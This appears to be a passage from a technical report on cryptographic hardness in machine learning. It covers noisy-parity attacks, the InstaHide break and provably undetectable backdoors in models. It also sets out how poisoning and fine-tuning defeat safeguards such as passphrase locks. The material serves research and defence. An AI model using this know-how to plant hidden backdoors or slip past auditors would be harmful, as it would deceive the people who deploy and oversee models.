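Any key that fits the examples will almost certainly predict new outputs with over 90% accuracy. But a learner who searches for one by trial and error may have to test an enormous number of keys. Researchers call this difference between having enough data and being able to use it a statistical-to-computational gap.

Such gaps also exist in problems that don't resemble ciphers. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and moving step by step towards more likely images. To do this they need the score, the direction in which probability rises fastest. Song (2024) proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* that estimating the score accurately can be computationally infeasible even with plenty of samples. The hard case is a distribution called Gaussian pancakes, which looks like ordinary bell-shaped noise except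 along one secret direction, where the points bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Brute-force search can find that direction from a modest number of samples, but an efficient method would contradict the standard assumption that certain lattice problems are hard. Ordinary neural networks can represent the score well, so the difficulty is entirely in learning it.

### What a learner has to achieve

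The standard definition of learning comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*. A learner receives examples $(x, f(x))$, where the inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $f$ is an unknown member of a known class of functions. It must output a hypothesis $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that an efficient learner must produce $h$ in polynomial time, and $h$ itself must run in polynomial time. In the original, distribution-free version, the learner must also succeed for every possible $\mathcal{D}$.

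A proper learner must output a function from the same class as $f$, while an improper learner may output any efficient program. Only hardness for improper learners is useful against attackers, who don't care what form their program takes. It is also harder to prove. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021), the freedom to output any efficient program makes it very difficult to base a proof on NP-hard problems, so all known proofs need stronger assumptions, either from cryptography or about random instances of a problem.

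### From unpredictable functions to unlearnable ones

In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator. Let $G$ stretch $n$ bits into $2n$, and call the two halves of its output $G_0$ and $G_1$. To compute the function on an input, start with the key and apply $G_0$ for each 0 in the input and $G_1$ for each 1. For the input 011, this gives

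$$f_k(011) = G_1(G_1(G_0(k))).$$

Evaluating the function on a 128-bit input takes only 128 runs of $G$, although a full table of its values would have $2^{128}$ rows. No efficient algorithm that can query the function can distinguish it from a table of truly random entries.

It follows that no efficient learner can predict the function. Keep only the first bit of each output, and suppose that a learner $L$ reaches 90% accuracy in at least 90% of its runs. We can use $L$ to build a distinguisher for a box that contains either $f_k$ or a truly random function:

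1. Whenever $L$ wants an example, pick a random input, ask the box for its value, and pass both to $L$.
2. When $L$ outputs a hypothesis $h$, pick one more random input $x$.
3. Ask the box for its value at $x$, and answer 1 if it equals $h(x)$.

If the box contains $f_k$, the distinguisher answers 1 with probability at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. If the box contains a random function, its value at a new input is a fresh coin flip that $h$ can't predict, so the distinguisher answers 1 with probability one half. With a million training examples and 128-bit inputs, the chance that the final input repeats one of the examples is only about $3\times10^{-33}$. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore at least about 0.31, which contradicts the security of the pseudorandom function.

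This argument covers every efficient learner, including a neural network of any design. It even rules out learners that are right only 51% of the time, because an advantage of 0.01 over guessing is not negligible. Letting learners choose their own inputs doesn't help either. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota et al., 2022) traces this point back to Valiant's 1984 paper.

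### How simple can an unlearnable function be?

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn because they are designed to be unpredictable. Kearns and Valiant asked whether much simpler functions are also hard to learn, and Servedio credits them with the first hardness results for improper learners.

The argument uses public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits to produce unlimited examples, each pairing a ciphertext with the bit it encrypts. A learner that could predict the bits in new ciphertexts would have learned to decrypt without the private key. If the encryption is secure, the decryption function with its private key built in must therefore be hard to learn. Any class of functions that contains it must also be hard to learn, because an efficient learner for the class would learn decryption too.

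Kearns and Valiant applied this to Boolean formulas and finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time. Daniely and Vardi describe learning automata of modest size as harder than breaking RSA or factoring certain large numbers. A large quantum computer could break RSA and factor those numbers, and the weaknesses disclosed in December may affect RSA too. Later proofs mostly use other assumptions, often about lattices.

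The newest result concerns juntas, which are functions that depend on very few of their inputs. Suppose each example has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and the label depends on only ten of them. A counting argument like the one for keys shows that about 7,300 examples are enough for 90% accuracy. But the best known method that works for every input distribution is essentially to try every set of ten attributes, and there are roughly $2.6\times10^{23}$ such sets.

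Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proved that nobody can do much better if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough. With $N$ attributes, of which $\log N$ matter, the known method takes time $N^{O(\log N)}$. If LWE with $n$ secret numbers takes time exponential in $n$, every learner needs roughly

$$N^{\log N/(\log\log N)^2},$$

so the exponents differ only by a small factor. Vardi relies on unstructured LWE, which November's quantum attack on structured lattices doesn't affect. Attacks that took slightly less than exponential time would invalidate this bound, but Vardi also proves a weaker one that could survive them.

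### Parity with noise, in numbers

A parity function has a secret list of bits $s$. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the input bits that $s$ selects are 1, and 0 otherwise:

$$y = s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_nx_n \pmod 2.$$

Without noise, parity is easy to learn. Suppose the secret has three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0. The first and third inputs differ only in $x_3$, and their labels differ, so $s_3=1$. The second example then gives $s_2=0$, and the first gives $s_1=1$. This procedure, Gaussian elimination, solves for hundreds of secret bits in a fraction of a second. But if the third label is flipped to 1, Gaussian elimination returns 010 instead of 101, which is wrong in every position.

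Now take a secret of 256 random bits and flip each label with probability $1/8$. A noisy label carries at most

$$1 - H(1/8) \approx 0.456$$

bits of information, where $H(1/8)\approx0.544$ is the uncertainty that the noise adds. Since $256/0.456\approx561$, about 561 examples are enough in principle. The true secret disagrees with about 70 of their labels, and a typical wrong one with about 280. The problem is that there are $2^{256}$ secrets to check.

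One way to avoid this search is to pick 256 examples and hope that none of their labels is wrong. If so, Gaussian elimination gives the secret, and the attacker can confirm it on the other examples. The chance that a batch has no errors is

$$(7/8)^{256}\approx 2^{-49},$$

so the attack needs about $7\times10^{14}$ batches. That comes to roughly $10^{22}$ operations on single bits, far fewer than the $10^{26}$ operations of a large AI training run. For 1,024 secret bits the chance falls to about $2^{-197}$, which puts this attack out of reach.

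It would be a mistake to conclude that 1,024 bits give 197 bits of security, because better attacks exist. The best known in general comes from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If an attacker adds examples together, the labels add too, but so does the noise. At a noise rate of $\eta$, the sum of $m$ labels is right with probability

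$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(1-2\eta)^m.$$

Gaussian elimination combines so many examples that this is almost exactly one half. Blum and colleagues combine far fewer by removing a whole block of input bits at a time. For 256 bits, an attacker could proceed like this:

1. Collect about $5\times10^{13}$ examples and group those whose last 43 input bits agree.
2. In each group, add one example to all the others, which cancels those 43 bits.
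3. Repeat with the next 43 bits, for five rounds in all.

Only 41 input bits remain, and each new example is the sum of 32 original ones. Its label is correct about 50.005% of the time, so ten billion of these examples are enough to identify the 41 secret bits. A standard technique tests all $2^{41}$ candidates together, so the attack takes around $3\times10^{14}$ steps, each requiring much less computation than solving a batch of 256 equations. For 1,024 bits in eight blocks, the same method takes about $2^{135}$ steps, so the security estimate based on the guessing attack was more than 60 bits too high.

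In general the method takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, slightly less than exponential, and Servedio reports that nobody has found anything faster for a constant noise rate. It also needs almost as many examples as steps. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes a variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than $n$ examples but takes longer, $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. An attacker with too little data can therefore partly compensate with more computing power.

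### Bounds that cover only some learners

Some hardness results need no assumptions because they restrict the learner. The best known are for Kearns's statistical query model. The learner can query the average of some property of the labelled examples but has no access to individual examples, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$. Each component of a gradient is such an average, so the model covers gradient descent on the full data with limited precision.

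Parity is hard to learn in this model even without noise. On uniformly random inputs, any two parity functions agree exactly half of the time, so a typical query gives nearly the same answer for almost every secret. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem showing that if a class contains $d$ functions that are uncorrelated in this way, doing noticeably better than guessing takes at least $\frac{1}{2}d^{1/3}$ queries or a tolerance no larger than $2d^{-1/3}$. For 256 secret bits, $d=2^{256}$, so the learner needs about $2^{84}$ queries or a tolerance of about $2^{-84}$.

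Gaussian elimination, however, solves the same problem from about 260 examples, because it uses individual labels rather than averages. A student with a laptop can therefore learn the function, even though the bound on statistical queries is correct and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

The statistical-query model resembles the way people train networks, but Daniely and Vardi point out that it doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which looks at training examples individually. A defender could easily misread a bound on statistical queries as a bound on training in general. Like a hitting-time bound for one family of attacks, it doesn't apply to attackers who choose a method outside that family.

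Chen and colleagues note that researchers have used lattice reduction, a code-breaking method that finds short vectors in lattices, to solve learning problems that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can solve. A proof that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm needs a cryptographic assumption. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) uses one to prove this for functions that were previously known to be hard only for restricted methods such as gradient-based learning.

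### Which neural networks are hard to learn?

In the proofs for neural networks, the unknown function $f$ is a small network, and the learner sees its inputs and outputs. Researchers had long known that learning $f$ is hard for some distributions over strings of bits, but they hoped it would be easy for more natural inputs. The usual test case is a standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve. The table lists results that apply to all polynomial-time learners. All the networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

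| Result | Hidden layers | Examples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | Three | Gaussian inputs, exact labels | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chen and colleagues | Two | Gaussian inputs, exact labels | Learning with rounding is hard |
| Chen and colleagues | A larger fixed number | The learner chooses the inputs, exact labels | LWE or the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard |
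| Li and colleagues | One | Gaussian inputs, slightly noisy labels | Approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard, even for quantum computers |

In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Learning with rounding resembles LWE but rounds the answers instead of adding random errors. The Diffie-Hellman problem underlies a common method for agreeing on keys. Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on statistical queries for networks with two hidden layers without relying on any assumption.

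Daniely and Vardi's method embeds a hard-to-learn function on bit strings in a network that takes natural-looking inputs, such as Gaussian noise. The network turns each input into a bit string by checking which coordinates are positive, then applies the function. ReLU networks can't jump abruptly from 0 to 1, so coordinates close to zero give values in between. The network detects these cases and outputs zero. Predicting the network's outputs still requires learning the original function.

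*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) bases its result on a network whose output zigzags along a secret direction. The small amount of noise in the labels matters because lattice methods can solve some related problems when the labels are exact, though they fail with realistic amounts of noise. The paper leaves open whether such a method could learn these networks when the noise is exponentially small.

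Real data isn't Gaussian, and many researchers think that images and text lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension than the raw data. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that this structure alone doesn't make learning easy, since networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn for certain low-dimensional distributions. Yet engineers train much larger networks every day. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the theorems show only that expressive networks can encode cryptographic problems if nothing restricts the data, not that practical networks are unlearnable. Song considers it an open problem to find assumptions that exclude the hard cases and still describe realistic data.

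### InstaHide and the wrong kind of hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on most randomly drawn instances. Security requires average-case hardness on the instances that people actually produce. A scheme for protecting training images shows what can go wrong when a designer has evidence only of worst-case hardness.

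Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, wanted hospitals to be able to train a shared model without revealing their patients' scans. Their scheme mixes two private images with $k-2$ images from a large public collection, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma\circ(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_kx_k).$$

The random weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ multiplies each pixel by $+1$ or $-1$. Networks trained on the encoded images remained accurate, though accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 94.8% to about 90%.

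Huang and colleagues estimated that identifying the public images by exhaustive search would take an attacker $10^{7(k-2)}$ steps, or $10^{28}$ for $k=6$. They argued that no method is much faster by relating the task to $k$-vector subset sum, which is hard for arbitrary lists of numbers. They acknowledged that "images are not worst-case vectors", but their own attempts to exploit this failed. They published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images with $k=6$.

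Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the sign flips but also loses the original signs. Next they trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private image, and used it to sort the encodings into groups. Finally they combined the encodings in each group to reconstruct the image. The attack didn't need to identify the public images, so the estimate of $10^{28}$ steps didn't apply to it. According to Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, the attack takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which costs less than $20.

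Carlini argues that the theorem about subset sum was true but showed only that some dataset would be hard to recover, not that ordinary photographs would be. The scheme also had no working security parameter. Mixing in more images should have strengthened it, but Carlini and colleagues found that doing so improved their attack.

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and that in their intended use attackers would see only gradients computed from the encodings. These are real limits on the first attack, but Carlini and colleagues had a second attack, for attackers who know the public images, that runs in linear time and works on a single encoding. One proposed repair was to randomly alter the images before encoding them. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2021)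 found that this stopped the original attack, but also presented a new attack that broke the repaired version.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that, in any scheme of this type, encodings that are more useful for learning can hide less. Suppose people can train accurate classifiers on the encodings for many unrelated questions, such as whether a picture shows an animal or whether it was taken outdoors. An attacker can train the same classifiers and run them all on one encoding. The combined answers describe the hidden image well enough to tell it from another.

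### Planted secrets and natural skills

These theorems don't prove that a model resists fine-tuning on the skills attackers usually want. Each of the hard functions above contains a secret chosen at random, such as a key, a list of bits or a direction. The proofs work because the examples reveal nothing about that secret that an efficient learner can use. Skills such as writing malware or planning experiments with viruses contain no such randomly chosen secret, and both people and AI models have learned them. If a developer's original model has the skill, its training run is a learning algorithm that works and whose resource requirements are known. No theorem can rule out learning by an attacker who has those resources.

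Distribution-free hardness theorems show only that every efficient learner fails for some function and some distribution of inputs, which could be different for each learner. This is weaker than what a defender needs, which is for all efficient learners to fail on the attacker's actual task. Cryptographic proofs do provide a single distribution on which all efficient learners fail, but it consists of ciphertexts or similar artificial data that attackers have no reason to train on.

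Attackers also have an advantage over the learners in these theorems because they hold the weights. If a released network computes a pseudorandom function, the key has to be in the weights in some form, but the proof that the function is unpredictable assumes the key is hidden. Pretrained weights also contain general knowledge that can make the remaining learning much easier, as in the one-step recovery of a model with no information about the answer.

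Finally, the theorems usually assume that examples show only an input and a final answer, but textbooks and worked solutions also show the steps in between. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), which studies models that learn from chains of thought, explains that these steps can reveal enough to make a hard problem easy.

Parity with noise shows how large the effect can be. Take the 256-bit secret again, but let each example also list the running total after every input bit, with each total wrong with probability $1/8$. Whenever $x_i=1$, the total should change at step $i$ exactly if $s_i=1$. The change that the learner sees is right if both neighbouring totals are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

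$$(7/8)^2+(1/8)^2\approx0.78.$$

With 200 examples, the learner has about 100 such changes for each secret bit, and a majority vote recovers all 256 bits correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Without the running totals, the guessing attack needed hundreds of trillions of batches.

A developer can still plant a secret, for example by training a model to show a dangerous skill only when given a random 128-bit passphrase. As with the 40-bit access code, unrelated data won't help an attacker guess the passphrase. But an attacker can get the skill without the passphrase by fine-tuning the model.

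## What has limiting the attacker to polynomial time bought elsewhere in machine learning?

Planted secrets have been more useful elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers have worked out which parts of several guarantees built on them hold against any algorithm and which hold only against efficient ones. Unfortunately, the best-developed of these guarantees protects a person who has tampered with a model.

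### Backdoors that an efficient auditor can't detect

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor wants to be able to flip the model's decision on any application by changing a few details, without the bank finding out. A hidden mechanism that allows this is called a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$ and also outputs a secret key. The other takes the key and an input $x$ and returns a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

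$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model with more than negligible advantage. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for auditors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for auditors who can read all the weights. The bank is therefore the party with limited computing power, so the assumption that some problem is hard helps the contractor.

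Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The contractor keeps a signing key and builds the matching verification key into the model. The model treats each input as a message $w$, a requested answer $y$ (0 or 1) and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

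To see any difference from the original model $h$, the bank would have to submit a valid signature, which it can't efficiently forge. Collecting altered applications from the contractor's customers doesn't help, because each signature works for only one message and answer.

A bank that reads the weights may notice the signature check. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, point out that the bank can also disable the backdoor without detecting it, by overwriting the part of each input where a signature would go. Hiding the check in published weights would probably require obfuscation, which is still far from practical for models.

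One of the paper's other theorems looks like a proof of training resistance. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one that computes the same function but whose gradient is exactly zero for every loss. The new network is one layer deeper and at most a constant factor larger. Gradient descent never changes it, so its hitting time is infinite.

The construction protects a backdoor from fine-tuning by adding redundancy, so that changing any single weight has no effect. Storing three copies of a number and using their median gives a similar result. A small change to one copy doesn't change the median, so the gradient for each copy is zero. An attacker who knows about the copies can delete two of them and train the third as usual. The theorem therefore protects a backdoor from a bank that fine-tunes its model without suspecting anything, but offers little protection from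 someone who knows how the redundancy works.

#### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when generating the random numbers. It draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a secret direction, much like the Gaussian pancakes in Song's hardness proof, instead of from a Gaussian.

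Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. The cosine of 60° is 0.5 and the cosine of 240° is −0.5, so each term changes sign and the answer flips. An efficient auditor who could tell the tampered vectors from untampered ones could also solve problems on unstructured lattices that cryptographers believe to be hard.

This backdoor is hidden, but people other than the keyholder can exploit it. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa later reported, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger alterations than the key provides.

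### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from auditors with unlimited computing power. Their networks take $n$ whole numbers as input. The first layer multiplies them by a random Gaussian matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. This matrix stays fixed during training, while the later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much.

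The key is a list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, even though the two inputs differ in every position. If a system recognises faces by comparing such outputs, two images that should be far apart could count as a match.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks $z$ at random and draws each row of $A$ from a Gaussian restricted to rows whose product with $z$ is tiny. A matrix drawn without a backdoor is likely to have such a $z$ too. For a given $z$, suppose a random row gives a small enough product with probability $2^{-n/m}$. All $m$ rows do so with probability $2^{-n}$, and there are $2^n$ possible choices of $z$, so we should expect about one to work. An auditor who finds such a $z$ by exhaustive search has therefore not proved that anyone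 tampered with the model.

The tampered matrices don't have exactly the honest distribution, because the procedure favours matrices for which more lists work. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of such lists rarely strays far from its average. The total variation distance between tampered and honest models is therefore at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and 1,000 rows, this is about 0.03. It shrinks as $n/m$ grows, but only polynomially, so it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

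The auditor can come close to this limit with a simple test, adding up the squares of the entries in $A$. In the example, this total averages a billion for an honest matrix, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. Tampering lowers the average by about 1,000, which gives the auditor an advantage of roughly 0.9%, too small to be useful for judging a single model. But if the trainer sold 10,000 models, each with its own tampered matrix, an auditor who combined the totals could tell them from 10,000 honest ones about 87% of the time.

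The other half of the result is computational. If learning with errors is hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference an efficient attacker can find, divided by the largest difference that the key produces. It is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

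and lower if the later layers distort distances. This guarantee can't be statistical, because an attacker with unlimited time would simply try every $z$.

| Construction | Can an auditor detect the tampering? | Can others exploit it without the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Not efficiently, if limited to queries | Not efficiently, even with the weights |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Not efficiently, even with the weights | Yes, after seeing one altered input, and they can find stronger alterations without it |
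| Gaussian first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Only with advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, however much they compute | Not efficiently, even with the weights |

These results are asymptotic and can guarantee nothing useful at realistic sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with $n=784$ and $m=256$. Ignoring constants, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02, but a backdoor is useful only if its strength is above 1.

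In a separate test with $n=100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30, the planted $z$ gave values of $\|Az\|$ below $10^{-9}$, while the best of three other algorithms got no lower than 0.03. This apparently large advantage for the key holder falls outside the statistical guarantee, because honestly generated matrices of this size almost never have such a good $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient auditors still couldn't detect the tampering, but they haven't proved it.

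The same secret could help an honest developer prove ownership of a model. The developer reveals $z$, which nobody else could have found efficiently, and anyone can check with two queries that the inputs 0 and $z$ give nearly identical outputs. This might help a developer identify a copied model, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from fine-tuning it. The proof also assumes the first layer stays frozen.

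### Altered inputs and poisoned data

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. A classifier is robust in the information-theoretic sense if almost no inputs have such an example nearby. It is computationally robust if an efficient attacker has only a small probability of finding adversarial examples, even if they exist.

Computational robustness would be valuable because adversarial examples are unavoidable for many distributions. For example, if each input is 10,000 independent fair coin flips and a classifier is wrong only when there are more than 5,100 heads, it is wrong on about 2% of inputs. Most inputs have close to 5,000 heads, so changing at most 201 flips is enough to make the classifier wrong on about 98% of inputs.

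Here the attacker can see which flips to change. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that a polynomial-time attacker can also find nearby errors in any classifier, if the $n$ parts of the input are independent and the classifier starts with a constant error rate. The attack changes about $\sqrt n$ parts, ignoring constants, and makes the classifier wrong almost always. It only needs to query the classifier and the correct answers, and to draw sample inputs. Earlier proofs that such errors exist used about the same number of changes, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time gains the defender almost nothing.

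The result for poisoned training data is broader. Suppose a learning algorithm trains on $m$ independent examples, and the resulting model has some constant chance of failing on a particular input. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show that an efficient attacker can raise that chance to nearly 1 by replacing about $\sqrt m$ examples, or about a thousand in a million. The replacements have correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack. The attacker can make each change as the data arrives, without knowing what comes later.

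The theorem about altered inputs doesn't cover real images, because their pixels aren't independent. The theorem about poisoning requires only that the training examples be independent of one another, which is a standard assumption whatever the examples contain.

#### A task where the limit helps

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a task on which efficient attackers do much worse than unlimited ones. They start with any classification task and add to each input a digital signature and the key for verifying it. The new classifier answers as before if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input. An attacker wins only by getting a wrong answer without being rejected.

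The attacker could try to replace the verification key with one of their own and sign the altered input themselves. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless the attacker changes many bits.

For example, suppose the original classifier is wrong on 2% of inputs, but changing five bits makes it wrong on 90%. Suppose also that the signature is 512 bits long and the code corrects up to 2,000 changed bits. An efficient attacker who can change 2,000 bits still succeeds only about 2% of the time, because any altered input needs a forged signature. An unlimited attacker changes the five bits, finds a valid signature by exhaustive search, and succeeds 90% of the time with at most 517 changes.

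Garg and colleagues also constructed a task with two possible labels on which the classifier can't reject any input. The label depends on whether the input contains a valid signature, and each input repeats its signature many times so that an attacker can't spoil every copy. Efficient attackers succeed with negligible probability, while attackers with unlimited computation can reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, or 50%.

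The limit helps on these tasks but not on Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's because whoever produces the data has added a hard problem that the attacker must solve. The data includes a signature. It depends on the whole message, and only someone with the signing key can compute it. In Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's tasks, the parts of an input are independent, so no part can carry information about whether someone has changed the others.

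Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit in the same way. A camera that signed its photographs would create a suitable task, but the classifier would reject every edited photograph, even one that was only cropped.

They also proved a converse. Suppose it is easy to draw inputs for a task and to check how far apart two inputs are. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. This follows because solutions to the problem "find a nearby input that this classifier gets wrong" are easy to check. So a defender can't get this kind of benefit without relying, at least implicitly, on a hardness assumption.

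### Detecting a bad input or answering it anyway

A defender who can't make a model robust may still be able to intervene when someone uses it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An honest trainer publishes a model $f$, and an efficient attacker who has seen fewer training examples sends it a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender flags the batch whenever $f$ would get too many answers wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may instead compute better answers.

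For classification, detection is provably possible exactly when mitigation is. To mitigate, a defender who can detect bad inputs uses $f$'s answers and flags the batches on which they are unreliable. To detect, a defender who can mitigate compares the better answers with $f$'s and flags the batch if too many differ. That comparison works because each input has only one correct answer. When a model writes text, two good answers to the same prompt can be completely different, so a disagreement isn't evidence of an attack.

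Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation works and detection is impossible. Inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level $k$ is another input at level $k+\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$ or above. With about $K$ training examples, a model can handle levels up to about $K$. An attacker feeds the model's answers back into it until an answer reaches a level the model can't handle.

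The defender can answer these inputs after drawing about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples, or on the order of 1,000 if $K$ is a million. But no efficient defender can reliably recognise them, even with polynomially many examples, because encryption hides the level of some inputs. A model can still compute an answer from an encrypted input without decrypting it.

The proof assumes secure signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and an advanced form of encryption. Computational hardness stops the attacker from making up valid high-level inputs, but it also stops the defender from detecting the ones the attacker obtains from the model. Mitigation also requires the defender to see each input before the user gets an answer, and the developer of a downloaded model doesn't see the inputs.

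### Computational differential privacy

Privacy research offers a long-running test of how much the weaker guarantee is worth. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and every set $S$ of possible results,

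$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including someone's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee is information-theoretic because $S$ can be any set of results, including one that no efficient algorithm could recognise.

Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, introduced versions that hold only against efficient observers. In one of them, every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ that sees the result must satisfy

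$$\Pr[A(M(D))=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(M(D'))=1]+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is negligible in the security parameter. Another version requires the results to be computationally indistinguishable from those of a procedure that is private in the original sense. Mironov and colleagues proved two definitions of these kinds equivalent.

Limiting the attacker to polynomial time helps when two parties each hold part of the data. Suppose two hospitals have yes-or-no test results for the same million patients and want to know how many results differ. They can use cryptography to compute a slightly noisy count together without revealing anything else to each other. For a moderate $\varepsilon$, the error is only a few patients. In 2010 Andrew McGregor and colleagues proved that any protocol with information-theoretic privacy must have an error of about $\sqrt n$ for $n$ patients,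 ignoring logarithmic factors, or on the order of a thousand patients in this example.

Limiting the attacker to polynomial time helps little in differential privacy when one organisation holds all the data and answers questions about it. In *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy in the Client/Server Setting*, Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich studied queries answered with a fixed number of real values. For many measures of usefulness, they showed how to convert any computationally private procedure into an information-theoretically private one that is about as useful and as fast.

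With such short answers, an efficient observer can detect any large difference that one person's record makes. For example, if the record made a count much more likely to exceed 40, the observer could notice by checking whether the count exceeds 40. A computational guarantee rules out such detectable differences, so for short answers it implies nearly the same thing as an information-theoretic one.

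In this setting, researchers have found only artificial tasks that can be done with computational privacy but not with information-theoretic privacy. In 2016 Mark Bun, Yi-Hsiu Chen and Salil Vadhan constructed a task that an efficient procedure can perform with computational privacy, but that no efficient procedure can perform with information-theoretic privacy. In 2023 Badih Ghazi and colleagues used much stronger cryptographic assumptions to construct a task that even procedures with unlimited computing power cannot perform with information-theoretic privacy. In both tasks, the definition of a useful answer involves cryptography.

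### Who plants the secret and who controls the model

In the backdoor and robustness results, the limit on computing power helps because one party introduced a secret before the other side acted. The contractor chose the signing key or the vector $z$, and the data producer signed the inputs. The hospitals also rely on random secrets they generate for their protocol. When nobody can add such a secret, as with independent coin flips or a simple count, efficient attackers do about as well as unlimited ones.

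A developer who releases a model can also plant a secret. With the signature backdoor, the secret can stay hidden even after the weights are public, because the model contains only the verification key.

But a lock that requires a signature has the same weakness as one that requires a passphrase. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the signature check or fine-tune the model to ignore it, whereas Garg and colleagues' attacker can change only the input.

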